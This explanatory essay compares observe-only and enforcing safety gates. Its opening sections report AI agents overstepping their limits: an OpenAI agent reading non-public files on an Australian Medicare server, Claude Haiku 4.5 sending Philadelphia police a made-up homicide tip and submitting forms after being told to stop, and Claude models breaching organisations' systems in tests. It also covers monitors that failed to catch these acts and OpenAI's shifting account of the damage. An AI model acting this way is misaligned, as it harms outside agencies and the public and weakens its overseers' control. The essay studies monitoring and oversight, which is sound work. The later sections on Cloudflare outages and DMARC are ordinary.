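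The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June in American time to 10 September in Australian time, so the gap is 83 days in a single time zone. A faster monitor could have shortened only the first two-thirds or so, which passed before OpenAI had documented the access. The rest passed between then and when OpenAI told the agency.

It's unclear whether a monitor was running. OpenAI says the model lacked the full set of safeguards in its public products, which could mean it had no monitor, a weaker one, or one whose output nobody was reading. Any monitor that ran failed to stop the access, and OpenAI attributes the discovery to a review of old records rather than to an alert. The company began that review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It has since added network restrictions and monitoring,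 according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

Before turning to the Medicare site, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the Institute of Health and Welfare. That attempt might have given a monitor an early warning, and pausing the session then would have kept the agent from reaching the Medicare site. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't notice the access either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

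OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. Its September email to the agency reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them, so a mistake in the first assessment can prolong the risk. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

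### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

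The police department says the tip was dated 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That detection delay of 72 days was longer than the 54 days in the Medicare case. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Again, it's unclear whether a monitor was running, and there is no sign that one flagged the tip in July. Claude's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for violations of those instructions might have had nothing to flag. Nothing on Anthropic's side blocked the submission. The harm was small mainly because the police department's own system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the centre that handles live crime information.

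Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before the company began reviewing the transcripts. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in that review, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

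Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, starting with a scan for signs of internet access. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At that scale, even an accurate scan for rare incidents can produce many false alarms. If a scan wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would produce about 48,000 false alarms from Anthropic's collection. Both companies had kept the records they needed, but records shorten the detection delay only once a person or a program reads them.

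Anthropic has since moved toward checks before execution. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person. In October, the company reported that its newer tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions had stopped all the reported cases in tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Catching those cases is a reasonable minimum requirement for a gate designed after them, but it doesn't show how the tools would do on new cases or how much ordinary browsing they would interrupt.

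### The cost of a period of observation

The harm to expect while a gate only observes is

expected harm = harmful actions per day × average cost of each × days of observation

Faster review can lower the average cost, but only the part that someone can still undo. Suppose agents take one harmful action a day for 30 days. Each does 10 units of permanent damage at once, and a further 2 units a day until somebody finds and repairs the problem. Review eventually finds every case:

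| | Harm per action | Harm from 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Review after 50 days | 110 | 3,300 |
| Review after one day | 12 | 360 |
| Immediate review | 10 | 300 |
| Gate blocks 90%, review of the rest after one day | 12 for each miss | 36 |

Cutting the review delay from 50 days to one removes nearly 90% of the harm, but immediate review removes little more because the permanent damage has already happened. Only blocking can reduce that damage, unless one harmful action leads to others that a quick pause would prevent.

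The Medicare case fits this pattern. Nobody can undo the agent's reading of the files, but the server's vulnerability remained a risk because somebody else might have found it. If OpenAI had emailed the agency on 12 August, the agency could have started repairs 29 days earlier. In the GitHub case, most of the damage was permanent once other people had read the proposal, so closing it quickly achieved little.

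The average damage from a harmful action is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. Suppose 999 in 1,000 harmful actions do 10 units of damage and the other does a million. The average is about 1,010 units, but a period with 30 harmful actions has a 97% chance of including none of the million-unit ones. In that case, an operator using the period's log would estimate an average of 10. Near misses such as the police tip and the command that timed out can help correct this underestimate, if the operator estimates how much damage they would normally have done.

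Observation also avoids false blocks. In the worked example of a million actions a day, observing for 30 days would let through 2,700 harmful actions that the gate would have stopped and avoid about 120,000 false blocks. If a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the harmful actions let through are as bad as 2.7 million false blocks, which outweighs the 120,000 avoided. Observation can still be worthwhile if the operator doesn't yet know the gate's false positive rate, which might be 20% instead of 0.4%.

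But the operator can often find that out quickly. At a million actions a day, the gate would produce about 400 flags in two and a half hours, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 10% if the flags are independent. A week of data shows how weekdays and weekends differ. After that, each extra day without blocking is as risky as the last but adds less information, mainly about unusual workflows.

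### Observing first or enforcing at once

False blocks can be especially disruptive for long-running agents, because even a low false positive rate makes at least one likely in a long session. A single false block at midnight can waste a night of computing time if the agent waits for its user. Users who repeatedly lose work this way will probably ask for an exemption or switch the gate off. Observing first lets the operator fix the worst causes of false blocks before they give users a reason to bypass the gate.

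Blocking can also defeat the purpose of a test. Researchers can't learn whether a model can break into a computer if a gate stops the attempt. Anthropic deliberately ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the usual cyber safeguards. In the incidents it reported in July, a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access they weren't supposed to have. An operator can leave an agent's behaviour unrestricted inside a test environment and still enforce a separate gate on traffic leaving that environment.

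After Anthropic's October disclosures, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that companies must assume a model is compromised and "contain it from the start", according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. He also wants an authorised person to be able to pause a model mid-task. Unlike containment, pausing depends on someone noticing a problem in time, so it would have done little in the Medicare or police case, where nobody at either company seems to have known that anything was wrong.

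The two kinds of error also tend to affect different people. When a gate wrongly blocks an internal agent, the company's own engineers lose time, and they complain to colleagues who can change the threshold. If an observe-only gate lets a harmful action through, the harm may fall on an outside agency that never agreed to the trial and may not know its source. A company that sets its threshold by the complaints it receives will therefore tend to observe for too long.

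The case for enforcing immediately seems stronger for internal agents that can reach outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have huge numbers of past sessions, so they can replay a new gate on those and find many of its false positives without exposing anyone to new harm. Replay won't show how agents respond to a block, but neither will observe-only mode. Observing first is easier to justify when the agent works in an isolated copy of a system or the operator can restore everything the agent changes.

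Immediate enforcement can still have drawbacks. Anthropic has cut off live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. These changes prevent accidents on live websites during those evaluations, but they also stop harmless browsing, and offline copies may be a poor test of how a model behaves on the real web.

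### Blocking only what can't be undone

A compromise is to block irreversible actions from the first day and only observe the rest. Claude Code's auto mode and AgentCore could both support a version of this. Auto mode has rules about what to block, and AgentCore can enforce some prohibitions while only logging the decisions of new policies.

Suppose that 2% of the million daily actions in the worked example are irreversible, such as publishing a document or sending a message. They include five of the 100 harmful actions, and each of these five costs as much as 10,000 false blocks. The other 95 cost only 20 each because someone can repair the damage. If the gate has the same error rates for both groups, the daily totals are:

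| | Cost of harmful actions | Cost of false blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe everything | 51,900 | 0 | 51,900 |
| Block irreversible actions only | 6,900 | 80 | 6,980 |
| Block everything the gate flags | 5,190 | 4,000 | 9,190 |

The compromise removes most of the harm with only 80 false blocks a day. It works better than full enforcement here because blocking the reversible actions would cause more trouble than it prevents. If a reversible action did more harm than about 46 false blocks, full enforcement would be better.

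The result also depends on putting every action in the right group. If the operator wrongly treats one of the five harmful irreversible actions as reversible, the gate no longer blocks it and the expected total rises by 9,000, to 15,980, which is considerably worse than full enforcement. When it's unclear whether an action can be undone, the operator should therefore block it at first and move it to the observed group later.

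Such a list can easily leave something out. In the police tip case, it forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting a form. A blanket rule against form submissions would have stopped the tip, but it would also stop many searches, since a search box is a form too. An operator could instead allow submissions only on approved sites, but this would block harmless ones elsewhere. Relying on the agent to recognise the final step is risky. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

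Reading data is harder to classify. Auto mode doesn't check local file reads because they change nothing. But when an agent reads non-public files on someone else's server, nobody can reverse the disclosure. A rule that blocked only deletions, payments and messages would have let the agent read the files on the Medicare server.

Reversibility can also depend on a sequence of actions. An agent might copy confidential data into a temporary folder, change the folder's permissions, and then share a link to it. The user can reverse the first two steps, but a gate may classify the third as routine sharing if it can't check the folder's contents. Hard blocks on single actions therefore work better alongside a monitor like OpenAI's, which reviews the sequence and can pause it before the last step. The monitor can prevent the disclosure only if it finishes its review before the agent shares the link.

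## Cloudflare's firewall: an outage caused by a rule that blocked nothing

Cloudflare runs a network of servers between its customers' websites and their visitors. When a request reaches one of these servers, a web application firewall (WAF) checks it for signs of an attack. The firewall uses rules that Cloudflare writes for all its customers, and can block any request that matches one.

In 2019, Cloudflare estimated a new firewall rule's error rates by running it in observe-only mode, which it called "simulate" mode. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how a rule in this mode took most of the network offline.

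### The outage of 2 July 2019

The rule was a minor, routine change to the detection of cross-site scripting. Events unfolded as follows, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | An engineer merges the approved change |
| 13:37 | The rule passes its automatic tests |
| 13:42 | The rule starts going to every server |
| 13:45 | The first alert goes out |
| 14:00 | Engineers identify the firewall as the cause |
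| 14:02 | They propose switching off the firewall worldwide |
| 14:07 | They switch it off |
| 14:09 | Traffic and processor use return to normal |
| 14:52 | They switch the firewall back on with a fix |

The rule being tested was supposed to block nothing, but evaluating it took up nearly all of Cloudflare's processing capacity for web traffic. Visitors saw error pages, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. The outage lasted 27 minutes. For another 43 minutes, customers' sites worked without the WAF and its older, proven rules, although Cloudflare's other protections kept running.

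Some weeks earlier, while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use, engineers had mistakenly removed its protection against patterns that use too much processor time. The automatic tests checked that rules caught attacks and let ordinary requests through, but they didn't check processor use. Timing the whole test suite wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the new rule hadn't made it noticeably slower.

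Switching off the firewall took five minutes because engineers normally logged in to the control panel through Cloudflare's own network, which was failing. Some had also lost access because a security feature disables rarely used credentials.

### How matching became so expensive

The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Graham-Cumming reduces its critical part to `.*.*=.*`. A dot stands for any character and a star for any number of repetitions, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Each `.*` first matches as much text as possible. If the rest of the pattern fails to match, the regular expression engine backtracks, which means it shortens the match one character at a time and tries again.

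On the text `x=x`, it tries six ways of dividing the text before it finds a match:

| First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x=x` | nothing | none left | No |
| `x=` | `x` | none left | No |
| `x=` | nothing | `x` | No |
| `x` | `=x` | none left | No |
| `x` | `=` | `x` | No |
| `x` | nothing | `=` | Yes |

This takes 23 steps, counting the smaller moves within each attempt. With two x's after the equals sign it takes 33, with three it takes 45, and with 20 it takes 555. All four counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the sign, and the formula gives about a million steps for 1,000 x's. Doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the work, because the engine has to try many more combinations of lengths for the first two parts.

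Failed matches take many more steps. If the pattern also requires a semicolon at the end, the engine needs 90 steps to find that `x=x` doesn't match. With 20 x's after the equals sign, it needs 5,353. After trying every division from the first character, it starts again from each later character in turn. Counting the steps this way reproduces both published figures and gives about 338 million for 1,000 x's. When the match fails, doubling a long text multiplies the work by about eight. Most requests aren't attacks, so a firewall rule spends most of its time on text that doesn't match.

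Computer scientists have known how to avoid this since 1968, when Ken Thompson published a method that follows all possible matches at once. It reads each character once, so doubling the text only doubles the work. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to switch to an engine with a guaranteed limit on running time.

### The cost of computing an unused verdict

A gate in observe-only mode blocks nothing, but computing its verdicts still takes processor time. *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an independent analysis of the outage, lists as a contributing factor that simulated rules ran on the same machines as enforced ones. A slow simulated rule could therefore take processor time from requests it could not block.

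A new rule can overload a server even if it slows only a few requests. Suppose a server has 10 milliseconds of processor time available per request and already uses 4. If the rule takes almost no time on 99% of requests but 600 milliseconds on the rest, it adds an average of 6 milliseconds and brings the server to its limit. A typical request would still look fast in a test, so engineers also need to test long and awkward inputs.

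An operator can avoid the danger by copying traffic to separate machines and running the new gate there, but this requires more hardware and creates another copy of customers' data. If the gate has to share machines with live traffic, a strict time limit can stop each evaluation before it does much harm. The log should record these timeouts separately, because otherwise a request the gate never finished checking would look like one that had passed.

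### Why firewall rules skipped the staged rollout

Cloudflare already had a staged rollout for its software. A new version went first to a location that served only employees, then to one with a small share of non-paying customers' traffic, then to three locations with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the world. The process could take hours or days, but firewall rules went everywhere at once through Quicksilver, a system that usually delivers a change to every machine in under 2.3 seconds.

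The reason was the need to respond quickly to new attacks. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability soon after it becomes public, and a firewall rule can protect sites until their owners install a fix. Cloudflare also changed its rules often, with 476 change requests in the 60 days before the outage, or about one every three hours.

A rule in simulate mode doesn't protect anyone, so sending this one everywhere within seconds only made the test data arrive sooner. Cloudflare's procedure allowed instant worldwide deployment for all rule changes, although only emergency rules that block attacks gain much from it.

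Cloudflare restored the protection against excessive processor use, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns, and planned to add speed measurements to its tests. It also decided to roll out rule changes in stages, as it does with other software, while keeping the option of emergency deployment during active attacks.

Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview* now describes a weekly cycle in which new rules spend their first week in logging-only mode. In spring 2026, Cloudflare moved new rules for flaws in Magento and Fortinet products from logging to blocking, but disabled another new rule after logging. The changelog doesn't give a reason, though too many false positives seem likely.

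Emergencies still justify skipping the week of logging. Cloudflare's *Changelog* includes an emergency rule that went straight to blocking, for a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. In October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) switched on default protections against two flaws in the programming language PHP before the flaws were made public. DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* puts the head start at about nine hours and reports that attack attempts passed a million soon after disclosure. *PHP2Shell*, by the competing firewall company Fastly, dates the first scan by a tool named after the flaws to ten hours before the official fix.

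A week of observation would have been far too long here, but a half-hour staged rollout would have taken little of the nine hours and could still have caught a fault like the one in 2019. Emergency rules can also start in observe-only mode if false blocks are a serious concern. Cloudflare did this in November 2026 with rules for a flaw called Java4Shell, according to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes*.

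### November 2025: a gradual change with sudden effects

More than six years after the simulate-mode outage, Cloudflare still sent many configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by the company's chief executive, explains how one such change caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, to consider. A database query generated this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to all its servers. On 18 November, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate entries. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, and the servers' software failed because it could accept at most 200.

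Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually across the database, but a staged rollout limits damage only if the effects of each stage are contained, and these weren't. Each time the query ran on an updated part of the database, it produced a bad file, which then went to every server. When it ran on a part that engineers hadn't updated yet, the network recovered. This cycle of failure and recovery made the outage look like an attack and slowed the diagnosis.

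Errors began between 11:20 and 11:28 UTC (Prince gives both times), and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers distributed an older file. All systems were back to normal at 17:06.

### December 2025: switching off the testing tool

On 5 December, Cloudflare began increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from another flaw in React. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers noticed during the gradual rollout that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off.

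They did this through the global configuration system, which reached every server within seconds. The tool worked through a special rule that made the firewall run a separate set of test rules. The off switch correctly skipped the test rules, but later code tried to read their results and failed because there were none. The bug had existed for years, but nobody had triggered it because Cloudflare had never used the switch on this type of rule.

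The failure affected sites that used both the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and its managed firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The change went out at 08:47 UTC, automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50, and traffic had recovered by 09:12.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that engineers removed the tool because it had effectively reached its capacity. The 2019 outage came from running a rule in observe-only mode, while this one came from turning the observation off. Both times, engineers could have made the change more slowly without leaving customers less protected. An off switch needs to be fast when a gate is damaging traffic, but this tool was only unsuitable for the new setting, so removing it wasn't urgent.

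### Staging configuration changes

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a programme to release configuration changes in stages, as the company already did with software. Teams would define measures of success, a rollout plan and waiting times, and the system would automatically reverse a change if any stage failed. The company aimed to cover all production systems by the end of March 2026.

One of the programme's own changes caused another outage on 20 February. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task for removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. A bug made the task request all customer-owned address blocks instead of only those awaiting removal. It withdrew about 1,100 of them, or 25%, in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it.

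The task worked through the blocks gradually, which limited the damage. At that pace, it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours. But nothing stopped it automatically. Restoring the affected customers took until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the engineer intervened, partly because the task had also deleted settings. Cloudflare was building a system to restore saved snapshots, but it wasn't ready.

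On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them in stages, monitors their effects and can reverse them automatically. Cloudflare said internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some presumably still do. As of mid-August, its published post-mortems included no later global outage, but they also omitted the February outage, so this is only weak evidence that the new system works.

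### How large the first stage should be

A small first stage greatly reduces the damage from an obvious fault. In 2019, Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic for 27 minutes, which is equivalent to losing all of it for about 22 minutes. The alert came three minutes after the rule's release. If the rule had gone to 1% of traffic first, and an automatic system had reversed it one minute after the alert, the equivalent loss would have been at most 2.4 seconds.

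Rarer faults take more traffic to detect. If a change makes one request in 10,000 fail at random, the rule of three implies that a first stage needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

That is enough only if a single failure identifies the fault, but in practice some requests fail without it. If one in 2,000 already fails, the fault raises the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. Detecting that increase with 95% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm takes about 600,000 requests, assuming the normal rate is known precisely from the rest of the network.

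| Normal failure rate | Requests needed | Time at 1,000 requests a second | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30,000 | 30 seconds | about 8 hours |
| 0.05% | 600,000 | 10 minutes | about 7 days |

A network with a million requests a second could find the fault in ten minutes with a first stage of 0.1%. A website with 100 requests a second would need a week with a 1% stage, so it should probably use a larger stage or accept that rare faults will reach everyone.

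A fault can also affect particular customers rather than random requests. If it affects one customer in 10,000, a first group of 100 customers has a 99% chance of including nobody affected, however much traffic they send. The group therefore needs to include the main combinations of software and settings. In December 2025, a first stage that used only the newer traffic software would have shown no errors.

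### Waiting times, health signals and reversal

The waiting time has to cover any delay before a change takes effect. In February 2026, the faulty task started ten minutes after its release, so engineers who waited only five minutes would have seen nothing wrong. In November 2025, the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, so engineers would have needed to watch several five-minute cycles.

*Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare decides whether a software release should continue, pause or be rolled back. In one example, the share of requests that end in a server error must stay below 0.1% over ten minutes. The one-in-10,000 fault would raise that share from 0.05% to 0.06%, so it would stay under the limit however much traffic the stage received. Engineers can detect it by comparing the first group with the rest of the network.

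Error counts also don't capture some firewall failures. Blocking a harmless request isn't a server error, so a rule could block thousands of customers by mistake without raising the error count. While a gate is in observe-only mode, the operator should monitor processor use, response times and timeouts as well as the flag rate. Once enforcement begins, the operator also needs to track completed purchases, logins or other signs that legitimate users are getting through.

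The health check is also a gate, since it can stop a release, and its threshold has the same trade-off. If it wrongly stops 5% of harmless changes at each of five stages, it stops about 23% of them overall. Brahmbhatt and colleagues replay data from past incidents to test how quickly their checks would have reacted. Running the checks on past releases that caused no trouble would show how often they raise false alarms.

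Automatic reversal mainly saves the time that people need to understand a fault. In December 2025, the change reached the whole network within a minute, but 21 minutes passed between the incident declaration and the reversal. The system that reverses a change should work even when the main network is down, and operators should practise using it. The system also needs a saved copy of the earlier state, because stopping a harmful change doesn't restore what the change has already deleted.

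### Failing open or closed

Operators also have to decide what happens to traffic when a gate can't check it. A gate that fails open lets everything through, while one that fails closed stops everything. Under its new policy, Cloudflare first uses the last working configuration, which it calls failing stale. If none is available, each service fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service.

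The formula for setting thresholds can guide the choice between failing open and failing closed. A broken gate provides no score, so the operator has to compare the base rate with the threshold instead. Failing closed has the lower expected loss when the base rate is above the threshold.

In the worked example, with a million actions a day and 100 of them harmful, failing closed for a day would stop 999,900 harmless actions, while failing open would let the 100 harmful ones through. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, failing open would be as bad as 100,000 false blocks, or about a tenth as bad as failing closed. Failing closed becomes the better choice if a miss is more than about 10,000 times as bad as a false block.

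Services can reasonably differ in whether they fail open or closed. During the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed, so people who couldn't authenticate never reached the protected applications. Its email filter lost one source of information and detected spam less accurately, but kept delivering mail. Letting in one intruder may do more harm than delaying many employees, while a few extra spam messages are usually better than no email.

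The default value that a failing gate returns also matters. In November, Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running after the bot model failed, but it gave every request a score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked likely bots then blocked many real visitors. Although the software had failed open, the effect for these customers was close to failing closed. Returning "no score" would have been safer if customers' rules could handle it.

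The calculation above also assumes that the base rate of harmful requests stays the same while the gate is down. If an attacker can make the gate fail, for example by sending a request that takes too long to check, that rate may be much higher during the failure. An operator could therefore fail open when an ordinary fault affects the whole service, but block an individual request that repeatedly exceeds its time limit.

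## Email authentication: domains that never leave monitoring

Cloudflare normally logs a new firewall rule for a week and then decides whether to enforce it. Email has a similar gate, but a domain owner can leave it in observe-only mode for as long as they like.

Anyone can put somebody else's address in the "From" line of an email. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) is a gate meant to stop messages that use a domain, such as example.com, without its owner's permission. The owner publishes a policy in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, and participating mail providers look it up when they receive a message with that domain in the "From" line.

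DMARC relies on two older checks. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a signature, which the receiver verifies with a public key in the DNS. A message passes DMARC if it passes at least one of these checks for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Mail that a newsletter company sends in a customer's name therefore fails DMARC if it passes these checks only for the company's own domain.

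The owner chooses one of three policies for messages that fail. With "reject", the owner asks providers to refuse them. With "quarantine", the owner asks providers to treat them as suspicious, usually by delivering them to the junk folder. With "none", the owner expresses no preference. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, forbids providers from changing how they handle mail because of a "none" policy. A domain with a "none" policy whose owner receives reports is in observe-only mode, which the standard calls monitoring mode.

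DMARC returns only pass or fail, so the domain owner has no score threshold to adjust. The owner can reduce false positives mainly by fixing its own senders.

### Finding legitimate senders in the reports

Providers normally send aggregate reports once a day, according to CISA's *BOD 18-01*, a directive on federal email and web security. The reports cover the policy the provider found and applied, the SPF and DKIM results, whether the domains matched, and the number of messages. They don't include the messages themselves, so the domain owner has to work out from the source whether the mail was legitimate.

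Suppose a company publishes "none" and receives these results for a month:

| Source | Messages | Failed DMARC | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own mail servers | 80,000 | 0 | Nothing to fix |
| Newsletter service | 15,000 | 15,000 | Legitimate, but signs with its own domain |
| Payroll provider | 500 | 500 | Legitimate, and unknown to the IT department |
| Mailing lists and forwarders | 1,500 | 600 | Legitimate, but outside the company's control |
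| Unknown servers | 3,000 | 3,000 | Forgeries |

If providers enforced "reject" at this point, they would refuse 16,100 of the company's 97,000 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 16.6%. Only 16% of the refused messages would be forgeries. Once the newsletter service and the payroll provider sign with the company's domain, the false positive rate falls to 0.6% and precision rises to 83%, with no change to the gate's test.

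CISA recommends authenticating the most critical services first, then looking for other legitimate mail among the failures. It advises against analysing the unauthorised senders in depth.

The reports can leave out legitimate mail. If a department sends one mailing a year, on a day unrelated to the trial, a month of reports has only an 8% chance of including it. Herr and Levine warn that some owners may need many months to be sure they have found everything. Providers don't have to send reports, and some reject a message as soon as it fails SPF, before they look up the DMARC policy. Those messages never appear in a DMARC report, so the owner can't see this earlier gate's false positives, such as legitimate messages that a valid DKIM signature would have let pass.

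### How many domains enforce

Two scans, five years apart, give the policies of domains with DMARC records:

| Policy | Popular websites, January 2017 | Registered domains, study published in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% |
| Quarantine | 10% | 11% |
| Reject | 14% | 37% |

The earlier figures are shares of the 30,594 valid records that *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found among the million most popular websites. The later ones come from *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022). Enforcement has probably become more common, but the samples are too different to show by how much. In the 2017 data, 48% of the domains without a server for incoming mail had a "reject" policy, compared with 12% of those with one. A broader sample may contain more domains that hardly use email, which would raise the share with that policy even if no owner changed anything.

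The scans also don't show how long each domain had been at "none". Some owners may have started a trial the week before. Others may have published the policy without asking for reports, in which case they are neither enforcing nor observing. CISA describes "none" as a temporary setting that is meaningful only with reporting.

### Reasons to stay at "none"

Large organisations often don't know everyone who sends mail in their name. In the example, someone has to talk to another department to find the payroll provider, and persuading the provider to change its settings may take months.

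Other failures are outside the owner's control. When a university forwards a graduate's mail to a private address, the message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list. A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, so Herr and Levine require domains at "reject" to also use DKIM. But mailing lists often add a footer or change the subject line, which breaks the signature.

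The owner, on the other hand, loses little by waiting. As with the AI companies' internal agents, false blocks hurt the operator, while misses mostly hurt outsiders, in this case the people who receive forged mail. Before blocking starts, someone has to read the reports and follow up with the senders, and nothing happens if they put that work off.

Domain owners can also stay at "none" deliberately, just as Nguyen and Tran chose to keep a completion checker advisory. Herr and Levine advise against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. The owner of such a domain may have studied the reports carefully and still have good reason not to enforce the policy.

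### Yahoo and the mailing lists

Yahoo took the opposite approach in April 2014, when it published "reject" for yahoo.com, a domain whose users posted to many mailing lists. A typical list forwarded messages with the Yahoo user's address still in the "From" line. The messages came from the list's server, so SPF didn't pass for yahoo.com, and any change the list made to a message broke Yahoo's DKIM signature. Providers that followed Yahoo's policy refused these messages.

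The refusals could also remove other people from the list, because list software treats repeated refusals as a sign that an address no longer works. Suppose a list has 1,000 subscribers, 300 of them at providers that follow "reject" policies, and it drops an address after five refusals. Five posts by Yahoo users would then unsubscribe all 300, while the Yahoo users might stay on the list.

Observe-only mode can reveal part of this problem in advance, because list messages fail DMARC whatever the policy is. It can't show the unsubscriptions, which happen only when providers start refusing mail. The reports also go to the domain's owner, but much of the harm in this case fell on list operators and subscribers outside that domain.

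According to Herr and Levine, mailing list software has since adopted workarounds. Some lists put their own address in the "From" line, and others rewrite the author's, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. ARC, a newer protocol meant to make these workarounds unnecessary, isn't widely used, and list operators still have to deal with the effects of early enforcement a decade later.

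The current standard calls for owners who want "reject" despite having such users to spend at least a month at "none", then the same length of time at "quarantine", and compare the results. It also forbids providers to refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy. Without other evidence, they should treat the failure as if the policy were "quarantine". Herr and Levine doubt that this advice will change much, since few providers make allowances for forwarded mail.

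"Quarantine" is gentler than refusing a message because the recipient can still find it, but it can make a mistake harder to notice. The sender usually gets an error notice when a message is refused, but may hear nothing when it goes to a junk folder.

### A deadline for "reject"

The US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 on 16 October 2017. It gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC policy of at least "none" with an address for receiving reports, and one year to reach "reject". Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and report their progress monthly from the second month, while the department scanned their domains to verify compliance. An agency that started monitoring on the 90th day had about nine months of DMARC reports before the "reject" deadline.

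Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* reports that Agari, an email security company, counted fewer than 10% of federal domains at "reject" when the directive came out and at least 74% a year later. eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* gives Agari's count as 15% in January 2018, around the deadline for "none". Most of the increase therefore came after agencies had started monitoring.

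Other counts were lower. The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit, found that 67% of domains met the deadline and a fifth seemed not to have started, according to Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018). Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* put compliance at 60.5%. Valimail, another security company, found that compliance rose from 4% to over 50% in a year, according to Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018). The companies didn't all count the same domains. Agari counted 1,144 and Valimail counted 1,315, according to SecurityWeek. The companies all sell email security, but even the lowest count shows much faster change than the two internet-wide scans do.

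Much of the progress was on domains that send no mail, where rejecting every message that claims to come from the domain causes almost no false positives. Shortly before the deadline, these "defensive" domains made up two-thirds of the domains at "reject", according to Agari's figures in SecurityWeek. Of the 278 domains that Agari counted as non-compliant at the deadline, only 28 sent no mail. If two-thirds of the 851 domains then at "reject" were still defensive, about 95% of the domains that sent no mail enforced the policy, compared with about 53% of those that sent mail.

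There was no comparison group without a deadline, but it's hard to think of another reason for such a sudden change. It's less clear whether agencies were ready, because the counts cover published policies and don't show how much legitimate mail agencies lost by enforcing them.

Denmark has since made "reject" compulsory too. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national rules, describes a 2023 order for public-sector domains and reports near-complete adoption. The Netherlands instead asks central government to use DMARC or publicly explain why not, and reported coverage exceeds 95%. That figure doesn't separate "none" from "reject", so it's weaker evidence of enforcement than the American counts.

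### Rules that accept "none"

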